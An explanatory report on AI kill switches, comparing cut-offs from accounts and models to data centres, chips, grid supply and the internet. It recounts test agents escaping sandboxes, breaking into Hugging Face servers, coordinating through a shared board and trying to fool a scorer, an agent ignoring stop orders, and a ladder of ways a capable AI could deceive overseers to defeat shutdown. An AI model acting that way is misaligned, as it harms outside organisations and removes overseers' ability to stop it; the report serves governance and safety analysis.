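# Shutting Down AI at the Data Centre: Emergency Kill Switches and the Alternative of an Internet Shutdown

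## What a kill switch is and where AI systems run

An AI kill switch is a prepared technical means of stopping an AI system quickly, together with someone's authority to use it. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain took up the idea in 2026, the same year that AI models under test broke into the computers of outside organisations. Some proposals would let a government shut down the data centre where a dangerous system runs. A data centre is the building that houses the computers, with their power, cooling and network links. A far broader measure is to disconnect the public internet across a region or a country, as governments have done for other reasons. The choice between these measures depends on how much has to be switched off to stop a dangerous AI system, and who else would lose service.

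An organisation can easily have the authority to shut down an AI system without the technical ability to do it as intended, or the ability without clear authority. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to suspend access to two of them for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic had no means of separating US users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that whoever has technical control over a shutdown need not be the technology's developer or owner, so the people responsible for a model and the people who can stop the machines may work for different firms.

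Refineries and chemical plants have had emergency shutdown systems for decades, and Feldgoise and colleagues take them as their model. Such a system needs a sensor, a rule and a safe state, meaning a condition in which the plant can be left unattended without getting worse. In a chemical reactor, for example, a gauge measures the pressure, and a small dedicated computer closes the valve that feeds the reactor if the pressure passes a limit that engineers set in advance. The reactor is in its safe state when the feed is shut and the vessel is cooling. Engineers often add a spring that closes the valve whenever the control signal disappears, so a power cut or a broken wire also leads to the safe state. The authority to shut down is also settled in advance, so the computer acts on its own and any worker near the red button may press it.

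Each part is harder to build for AI. No gauge gives a single number for how dangerous a system's actions are, so a person or a monitoring program has to judge what the system is doing. The safe state is also less complete, because halting a model prevents new actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an AI agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, in which case stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. A reactor also stands in one place, with its valve next to it, which is often not true of an AI system.

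### Where an AI system physically exists

A trained AI model is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with access to the file can copy it, and deleting one copy does not affect the others. The model can produce output only when its weights are loaded into the memory of AI chips, which combine them with an input to compute the output.

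Training is the process that sets the model's weights. The chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The chips have to exchange results at nearly every step before any of them can continue, so a slow connection leaves them all idle. Developers therefore wire thousands of chips together into a cluster, which usually fills part or all of one data centre. A large training run can occupy the cluster for weeks or months.

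Inference, running the finished model to get output, is much less demanding than training. The weights stay fixed, and each user's request can be processed independently. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits in the memory of a single server with eight recent AI chips, whereas training it can take tens of thousands of chips. An operator can put a full copy on each such server and spread the servers across many buildings and countries. If one building goes offline, software sends its requests to another. Closing one site can therefore halt a training run, at least until somebody restarts it elsewhere from a saved copy of the weights, but it may barely affect a service that runs from twenty sites.

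Smaller models need even less hardware. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says that AI is already on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." This is true of AI in general, but it matters less for the most capable models, which do not fit on a phone. Capable open-weight models are harder to shut down, because their developers have published the files for anyone to download and cannot withdraw a model from someone who runs it on their own machines. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets, needed to analyse a break-in on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the safety filters of commercial AI services blocked the work because it involved real attack code, so the company ran the open-weight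 model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

Who shares a building matters as much as how many buildings there are. Some AI companies have sites to themselves, and closing one mostly hurts the owner and its customers. Many others rent from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The provider rents out computing to thousands of customers at once from a group of data centres called a cloud region. Its software assigns customers' work to machines, so a hospital's records may be in the same hall as an AI model. In a colocation building, the landlord supplies the space, power and cooling, and the tenants bring their own servers. The landlord can cut the electricity to one tenant's racks but normally cannot see what the machines are computing. One AI system may therefore involve up to four parties: the developer who trained the model, the deployer who puts it to use, the operator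 who runs the building and the tenant who rents machines in it.

An AI agent is a model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running code or opening web pages, and reports the results back to the model. The program and the model can run in different buildings. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* gives the example of a European company that moves its AI application to a data centre in Frankfurt, where the application may still call a model hosted elsewhere. Gulf News reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in guidance published in August 2026 that stopping agents' own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to cut the connection between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

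Commentators disagree about whether a data-centre shutdown would work. Mondaq argues that disconnecting users from a data centre, or closing it, would be effective because third-party data centres currently host nearly all AI. The Indian Express (2026) reports that most experts consider kill switches impractical, partly because AI systems run across many data centres around the world, with backups. Both can be right about the facts. Nearly all capable AI runs in data centres, so an authority has something to switch off, but switching off one is seldom enough because a widely used model runs in many of them.

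### Why the idea became prominent in 2026

Off switches for AI are an old proposal that made no progress for a long time. Nearly two years before the 2026 debate, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required them. By the spring of 2026, AI models had become good at finding security holes. Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos had found thousands, and then gave selected technology companies access to it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that a group of British MPs, with the campaign group Control AI, wanted the government to have the power to close data centres in an AI emergency. They proposed this before any AI company had disclosed a large break-in by its own models.

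OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made such a disclosure on 21 July and later called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act before the end of July. Other bills followed in September, and none is known to have become law by December 2026. On 18 September Newsom, who had vetoed the earlier bill, ordered a panel of experts to study kill switches. The Indian Express links the change of mood to the hacking incidents and to a run of public warnings in September, including a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a worldwide slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI.

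### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been running agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, which could itself reach the internet. The agents got out of their sandboxes by exploiting flaws in Artifactory. They also left notes there that agents working on other tasks could read.

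Once online, the agents collected leaked Hugging Face credentials and used them together with flaws in the company's servers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which examined the week from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, as reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

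Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and stopped it on its own systems. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. If a minister had had the power to close a data centre that week, nobody could have said which one to close. The dates below come from accounts published by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

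| Date in July 2026 | Who acted | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI | Took the compromised package store offline; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen credentials |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | Stopped the running ExploitGym tests, blocked new ones and cut the test machines' outbound traffic |
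| By 23 July | OpenAI | Reported all work with the prototype's model family shut down, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Stopped all training and inference of the prototype and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI | Found and shut down one more version of the model, in light use |

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to stop the tests. It did not find the last running version of its own model, on its own machines, until 29 July, despite having strong reason to search thoroughly. Noticing the problem took longest. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could go on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another team had seen agents using the message board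 and reaching the internet a month before that. OpenAI had the ability and the authority to stop the test in June but let it continue.

OpenAI never closed a data centre, and it says that its products and its customers' data were unaffected. That is some evidence for narrow measures, though OpenAI was stopping its own models on its own machines and wanted to succeed. However, by 19 July the agents had administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research cloud and, according to Axios, could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's monitoring tool. Agents with that much access might be able to interfere with a stop command that runs on the same systems, which is a reason to want a switch outside those systems.

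The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, making up three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. A misconfigured environment at an outside testing partner had left the internet open, so the models did not have to break out, and their instructions said that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, but the earliest incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. This supports TechRadar's argument that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented these cases. Anthropic's follow-up of 31 August, *Improving our alignment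 and security efforts* (2026), reports that the company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta has reported similar break-ins by its models during testing.

OpenAI has since built something close to the industrial emergency stop. Its sensor is a set of monitors that watch what the models do. Under a rule OpenAI set in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI also halted some training of its newest models for two weeks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported, and kept its largest planned run on hold. The stopping mechanism came in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the jobs on its research machines and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops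 AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains the steps. Every job registers and receives an identifier, and the software that runs the model on the chips checks that identifier with Control Room before it answers a request. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system marks its identifier as stopped. The job's own code keeps running, but its next request gets no answer. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the traffic. If Control Room itself fails, output stops, like the valve with the spring. The mechanism works only if the software makes the check, so it would not stop a copy of the weights running on somebody else's machines.

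## The levels at which an AI system can be cut off

OpenAI's Control Room can stop one job while the rest of the building keeps running, whereas throwing the building's main breaker would stop every job there. The two measures differ in scope, meaning everything that a cut-off stops, including services unrelated to the target.

The scope of a cut-off is everything it stops. It can include bystanders, which are not part of the dangerous system, and it can miss parts of the system, which then keep running. Suppose a model runs evenly from twenty buildings and a government closes one of them, where forty other firms also rent space. The forty firms lose service, but 95% of the model's capacity stays online. A wide scope therefore doesn't show that the target has stopped. The number of bystanders also doesn't measure collateral harm, which is the damage to people who have no part in the emergency.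 A hospital with records in the closed building barely notices if a second site takes over at once, but may have to turn patients away if it has no second site.

The scope of a shutdown depends on what is technically possible, whatever the wording of the order. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic named only foreign nationals, but it cut off every customer of two models. The commentator adakonig reports in *The Wrong Lever* that the Commerce Department gave the company ninety minutes on 12 June, and that both models were unavailable for nineteen days, until the order ended on 30 June. Within hours, European politicians were calling it a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, which argues that the public record does not support that reading.

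### Eight levels, from one account to the internet

The table is ordered roughly from the smallest usual scope to the largest. The speeds assume that someone has already decided to act and has the staff and tools ready. In a real emergency, deciding and preparing may take longer than the cutoff itself.

| Level | Who holds the control | What else stops | How fast | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
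| User account or credential | The model's provider, or the firm running the agent | The customer's other work on that account | Seconds to minutes | Restore access or issue new credentials |
| Model | The developer, and any cloud firm that serves the model | Every customer's use of the model | Under a minute with a prepared tool, otherwise hours | Turn the service back on |
| Chip | Whoever runs the machine; a remote licensor, if such chips existed | Other work on that chip, and any job that needs it | Seconds on site; with licences, when the current one expires | Restart the chip or renew the licence |
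| Rack or cluster | The building's operator, the cloud provider or the tenant | All jobs on those machines | Minutes | Restart and reload saved work |
| Whole data centre | The operator | Every tenant in the building | Minutes if abrupt, hours if orderly | Restart the building in stages, possibly over days |
| Network links of one site | The operator and the carriers whose cables enter the building | Everything that outsiders reach there; the machines may keep running | Minutes with the operator's help, much longer without | Reconnect the links |
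| Grid supply of one site | The utility or grid operator | Neighbours on the same line, if the utility cannot cut the site alone | The supply stops at once; the site runs on while its backup power lasts | Restore the supply, then restart whatever stopped |
| Public internet | Many network operators, usually on a government's order | Nearly everything online in the area | Minutes to days | Reconnect the networks |

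The smallest cut-off is one person stopping one agent. Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. It continued despite her repeated instructions to stop, and she had to shut it off herself. Because a model may not follow instructions, a cut-off at any level has to work outside the model.

Software firms now sell controls of this kind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft business. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and the tool then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs. The shutdown can be reversed once the agent is judged safe again. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the example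 of a finance agent that sends transactions to the wrong place. The switch disables the agent and blocks its access until staff have restored the last known good configuration and investigated the cause.

Shutting off a model does not necessarily stop an agent that uses it. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that if an agent's harness, the program around its model, loses its connection to one company's model, it can switch to another company's or to a Chinese one. Because a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops.

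Nguyen is right about the switching, which seriously weakens any plan that relies on one developer's off switch. The conclusion is less certain. A harness needs a working account with some provider, and providers who know what to look for can refuse it. An internet shutdown would also fail to stop an agent whose harness and open-weight model are on the same machine, though it would cut the agent off from the outside world.

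A developer can also restrict a model to varying degrees. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the bill introduced in July 2026 would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Throttling limits how much work a service does. It would slow a dangerous agent and give responders time, and ordinary customers would have a worse service instead of none.

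### The CSET scheme: every level has a precise and a blunt option

In their November 2026 scheme, Feldgoise and colleagues, who work with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort kill switches by level, owner and the action the owner takes. The levels run from the hardware and buildings that an AI system needs up to the software and communications through which it acts. The owner is whoever has technical control at a given level and can carry out the order.

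They point out that each level offers both narrow and broad actions. At the network level, an operator can block a single IP address, the number that identifies a machine or connection on the internet, or cut the links between many addresses. At the infrastructure level, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. We can therefore infer almost nothing about scope from the fact that a government wants a "network measure". Blocking one address affects fewer people than withdrawing a popular model, even though the internet is at the bottom of the table above and the model is near the top.

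The right action depends on the incident. For a criminal who misuses a commercial model through an ordinary account, Feldgoise and colleagues list filtering addresses, limiting access, blocking harnesses and disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without the deployer noticing may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between those who control them. Whoever issues the order has to find out where the incident originates, which measure will stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

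These questions are sensible, but the first can take days to answer, as it did after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The scheme lists options but sets no order for trying them, and no limit on how long to look for that answer before settling for a broader cut.

### The Brown University ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges six responses to an out-of-control AI as rungs on a ladder. For each response, it gives the people who would have to act and the reason the action might fail. The report was published on 28 October 2026 and covers only authority inside the United States.

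| Rung | Action | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or cancelling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows of |
| 3 | Model-level shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
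| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Firms that carry traffic between networks, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private firms each have to close a path, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
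| 6 | Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The first rung stops nothing, but it is on the ladder because every other rung needs someone to notice the problem. Rungs 2 and 5 involve much the same physical act, cutting a connection, but on rung 2 the developer or cloud provider cuts its own link willingly, while on rung 5 the government forces outside firms to do it. The ladder therefore ranks responses partly by scope and partly by whose cooperation is missing. Colgan and colleagues put grid disconnection last, on rung 6, because they consider it the least precise and costliest response, and they call it a weak backstop at best. But if the utility can cut one site alone, rung 6 stops no more tenants than rung 4 does. It is then worse mainly because the power is cut from outside,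 which gives the operator no chance to save anyone's work, and because it may not stop the machines at all.

Colgan and colleagues argue that failures at the six levels are related. They name four ways the upper levels could fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or the people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring those people, or by feeding them false logs. If each level failed one time in five and the failures were unrelated, all six would fail about once in 15,600 emergencies, but that figure does not hold if one cause can defeat several levels at once. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how capable the system is. Colgan and colleagues point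 out that agents in testing have already shown signs of evading monitoring and have obtained credentials their operators did not know about, which are the failures at the first two levels. None of the incidents they describe there reached the third.

They also set aside agents that can re-establish themselves on other computers faster than people can detect them and issue an order, saying that pulling the plug is unlikely to work in that case.

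### Cutting off the chips

Anyone with access to a server can unplug its chips. A more ambitious idea is a chip that stops working when a remote authority withdraws permission, regardless of who owns it or where it is. The ladder does not include this option. If such chips existed, a government could shut them down without the operator's help and without knowing about every cable into the building.

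*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how an AI system might be cut off at the level of the chip. Every high-performance data-centre chip would carry a security module, a small protected circuit that checks that the chip's built-in software is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require one, that the chip holds a current operating licence. The licence would be a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. The proposal was aimed more at smuggling than at runaway AI, and CNAS thought export controls were the most promising early use. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the system, since many of the parts were already on sale but could not withstand a well-resourced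 attacker with physical access to the chip. A paper from the same period by academics and industry researchers, including some from OpenAI, also raised the possibility of regulators disabling chips remotely, according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*.

A chip that needs a licence stops when the licence runs out, so the speed of a shutdown depends on how long licences last. If they last 30 days and the renewal dates are spread evenly, refusing every renewal stops half the chips within 15 days and the rest within 30. One-hour licences would stop them all within an hour, but a fault or break-in at the licensing office could then just as quickly stop every chip that depends on it, including those used by hospitals and banks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats licensing as something governments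 and developers might adopt later, if the risks justify it or the chips go to less trusted users.

Chip makers have not adopted built-in kill switches. In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over what it called "serious security issues", claiming that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its processors have any such feature and argued that they never should. It said a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to seize, and that customers would stop trusting American hardware. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government a way in, and in which researchers soon found basic flaws.

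Nvidia also sells chips abroad, so it has a commercial reason to say this. The argument is strongest against a secret switch, whereas CNAS proposed an open licence that the chip's owner knows about. An open licence still has a single point of failure, because anyone who holds or steals the power to renew every licence can stop every chip.

Since then the industry and Congress have worked much more on finding chips than on stopping them. Nvidia developed monitoring software that customers install on their own servers, and describes it as read-only, with no ability to change how a processor works. Tom's Hardware concludes that the company could learn from it that some of its chips had been smuggled to China and still be unable to switch them off. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool,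 Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Location checks of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building to shut down.

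The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to passing, is meant to check whether exported chips have been diverted. It had not been enacted by early December 2026, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then have to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), a critic who wants faster action, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version gives the department a year to impose the first requirement, which periodic visits by auditors would satisfy. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory for about four years. The quoted passages do not require chips that can be shut down,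 and they concern exports, so they do not cover chips installed in American data centres.

A control beside the chip does exist. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry, which Nvidia announced in the autumn of 2026. Sentry runs on a data processing unit, a separate processor in the server, and monitors an agent's actions from there. If the agent tries to cross a boundary set in advance, Nvidia says, Sentry quarantines it within milliseconds. Running the control on a separate processor addresses a weakness exposed by the July incident, when agents had administrator rights on some of the systems that were supposed to control them. But Sentry is part of what Nvidia calls a reference design, which server builders and data-centre owners can choose to follow. Despite the headline, it gives no outside authority a switch, and it targets only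 one agent on one machine.

Other proposals would limit what chips can do without turning anything off. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that for about ten years manufacturers should make only inference chips, which can't train new models. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, wrote in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that existing models would go on running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes limits on the connections between chips in its list of possible data-centre controls. Such limits would mostly slow training. An agent already doing damage needs only inference, so neither idea would help much against it.

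### Where the levels are easy to confuse

A single building can contain several of these levels, and people often say "shut down the data centre" when they mean something smaller. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that cloud providers can already monitor and control how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it. A provider with one dangerous customer can therefore stop that customer's machines by software and leave everyone else's running. Closing the building would also stop the machines of every other customer whose work is there.

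Subletting makes the word "tenant" ambiguous. A neocloud may rent half a hall from a landlord and rent its chips on to fifty AI companies. The landlord's tenant is the neocloud, and cutting the power to its racks stops all fifty companies. The neocloud can stop one of them without stopping the others. An order telling "the operator" to stop "the tenant" could therefore stop one company or all fifty, depending on which firm received it.

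Customers lose a chatbot whether its site is isolated or switched off, so the two measures differ mainly in their effect on the machines inside. If the operator cuts every outside link but leaves the power on, an agent in the building can no longer reach a bank or a hospital, and investigators can examine it while it is still in memory. However, it can also go on computing, or interfere with any equipment on the building's internal network. Cutting the power stops the agent but wipes the chips' working memory, and with it some of the evidence. Isolation is quicker to reverse, which makes it an attractive first step when nobody is sure what is happening. Its weakness, as on Brown's fifth rung, is that one forgotten cable may be enough for the agent to keep its access.

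Cutting a site's links can have the same effect as stopping its machines if the machines need outside permission to run. A model that has to check with a control service before it answers, as OpenAI's research models do, would stop answering within seconds of its last permission expiring, provided that the control service was outside the isolated building. If the service ran inside the building, the model could carry on. The effect of cutting the links therefore depends on a design choice that the firm made long before the emergency.

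Disconnecting a data centre from the grid does not necessarily shut it down, because most large data centres have other sources of electricity.

Cloud providers usually divide a region into zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power supply, so that a customer's work, including an AI model, can survive the loss of one building. Closing the whole region stops every customer who kept everything there, possibly including well-known websites, and from the outside that can look like an internet failure. But traffic between other networks still flows, and customers in the provider's other regions still have their machines. A single company can also close and reopen a region, which no single company could do to the public internet. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in a paper on rogue AI that measures against the internet would severely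 disrupt essential functions of society and would probably be incomplete anyway, because the network has so many alternative routes. An internet shutdown also leaves the wiring within each building intact, so a cluster that was training a model could finish the job.

Vermeer has also said that at the level of one building a kill switch "could be trivially easy", perhaps just a matter of pulling a plug. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut a system's power fast enough. Both can be true, because Vermeer's remark fits a technician who is in the building and willing to act, while the officials in the Brown report would first have to find the right building and then get someone to let them in.

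## How a data centre is shut down

Even Vermeer's willing technician has to decide what to switch off. Axios notes that the most powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. An operator can stop the software, shut down the servers, disconnect the network or cut the electricity. Measures closer to the power supply rely less on the machines carrying out commands, but most cause more damage.

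### From the software down to the breakers

The gentlest method uses the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster. An administrator cancels a job by its number. The scheduler typically signals each of the job's processes to exit, waits about half a minute, and then kills any that are still running. The pause lets a well-written program save its work. A training run that can't save in time has to restart from its last checkpoint, a stored copy of the weights and the state of the training. A developer that saves every hour loses at most an hour's work on perhaps tens of thousands of chips, which is expensive but not a disaster.

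Shutting down inference requires a different command. The software that manages an inference service keeps a set number of copies of the model running and replaces any that stop, so an administrator has to set that number to zero instead of killing the copies one by one.

Cancelling a job leaves the servers, storage and network running, along with any process that the scheduler did not start. An agent with administrator rights, like the agents in the July break-in, could start a process outside the scheduler or put the cancelled job back in the queue. Whoever runs the cluster controls the scheduler. In a colocation building that is usually the tenant, so a landlord acting alone has to start by cutting the electricity to the racks.

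Almost every server has a second, much smaller computer on its main board, called the baseboard management controller, which has its own network connection and draws a little power even when the server is off. Administrators use it to repair crashed machines because it works even when the server's operating system doesn't. The controller can also force the server off, much like holding down the power button on a laptop, and a script can send that command to thousands of servers within minutes. Software running on the server can't normally block the command.

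A forced power-off wipes the server's memory, which holds what the agent was working on, the passwords it was using and often the keys to the encrypted disks. Without those keys the disks may be unreadable. The power-off can also corrupt files that a program was writing at that moment. The controllers, network switches and cooling stay on, so anyone with the controllers' passwords can turn the servers back on remotely. Security researchers have found serious flaws in these controllers more than once, so responders would be wise to disconnect the management network once the servers are off.

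Facility isolation happens at the border routers, where the building's internal network meets the carriers' cables. An administrator can shut the ports that face outwards, which stops traffic both ways. A milder option is to withdraw the site's routes, the announcements that tell other networks how to reach it. Replies from outside then no longer arrive, but machines inside may still be able to send packets out. Neither measure affects a tenant's private line, a direct fibre to another building of the same company, or the separate connection, often a mobile modem, that operators keep for repairs.

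Isolation destroys no data and leaves the memory intact, but it can lock out the responders. If they manage the servers through the same routers, closing the ports means somebody has to travel to the site. Facebook's engineers had this problem on 4 October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command cut the company's data centres off from one another and from the internet. They had to go to the buildings, where physical security slowed them down, and the outage lasted about six hours.

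In an emergency, isolation should often come first, because a copy of the weights can leave quickly. Sending out a terabyte, enough for a trillion-weight model, takes roughly 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

Transformers lower the voltage of the electricity from the utility, and switchgear (cabinets of large circuit breakers) divides it among the halls. The uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries between the switchgear and the racks, can feed the racks without a gap if the power fails. The generators usually connect upstream of the batteries. Opening the breaker where the utility's power comes in has the same effect as a power cut, so the batteries take over and the generators start. To stop the computers, the technician has to open the breakers between the batteries and the racks, or cut the utility's power, disable the generators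 and let the batteries run down.

Opening the right breakers stops the racks in a fraction of a second. As with a forced power-off, the contents of memory and any unsaved work are lost. Storage and network equipment on the same supply also shuts down, and some old disks and power supplies will not restart. An electrical arc at these voltages can badly injure the person operating a breaker, so the work requires trained staff in protective clothing. The computers must be switched off before the cooling, because liquid-cooled chips at full power overheat within seconds if the pumps stop, leaving only their built-in protection to prevent damage.

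Sudden changes in load also strain generating equipment. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that ordinary swings in AI workloads have damaged on-site power plants, breaking cranks off small gas engines and cracking turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. An emergency stop is a single swing, so it probably adds little wear, but it is the largest swing possible. A site that makes its own power should reduce the load over several minutes if there is time.

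Many machine rooms also have an emergency power-off control, usually a covered red button near the door. It protects firefighters, who may have to use water around live equipment. One press disconnects the room's computers from both mains and battery power and shuts off its dedicated air conditioning. In the United States, the National Electrical Code requires this control in computer rooms designed under its more relaxed wiring rules. Owners who worry about somebody pressing the button by mistake may prefer to follow the ordinary rules and leave it out. The code also lets certain critical sites omit the remote power-off control if they meet several conditions, including always having qualified staff available to meet the fire crew and explain how to cut the power. A button normally covers one room or zone, so shutting down a campus might take dozens of presses, and each one stops every tenant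 with racks in that area.

### Why cutting the grid supply does not stop the site

A government facing an uncooperative operator might ask the utility to cut the power, but engineers design data centres to survive the loss of the grid. At Microsoft's sites the batteries need to last only about 30 seconds, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Data Centers Use Diesel Generators?*, because by then the diesel generators have started. One widely used series of generators can accept load in less than ten seconds. Operators also buy many more generators than they need. A site in Loudoun County, Virginia, has 245 generators with a combined capacity of 715 megawatts (MW) and an expected demand of about 360 MW, so half the generators could fail and the rest would almost meet demand. Sites typically store enough diesel for 24 to 96 hours, and tanker trucks can extend that indefinitely.

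Colgan and colleagues support this point with two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Backup power did the same in three events in northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world.

Reuters (2025) established from regulatory documents and interviews that a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line near Fairfax on 10 July 2024. Voltage sagged six times in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. On 17 February 2025 another high-voltage line malfunctioned, and about 1,500 MW again moved to backup power. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that this load came from roughly 40 data centres that had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

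The largest event came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. It was unrelated to the rogue agents OpenAI was still dealing with at the time. According to PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage on the grid, which led others drawing 1,099 MW to switch as well. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Its operators cut generation and brought the system back within limits in nine minutes.

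No utility cut these sites off. The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (2026) reports that Dominion Energy, the local utility, insisted after the 2026 event that the data centres' own control systems had moved them to backup. The events are still good evidence of what would happen if a utility did cut them off, because the same equipment would respond in the same way. They are weaker evidence of how long the sites could run on backup, because Dominion says the 2026 transfer lasted only a very short time. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites Virginia regulators on data centres that ran on backup for several days after a station outage.

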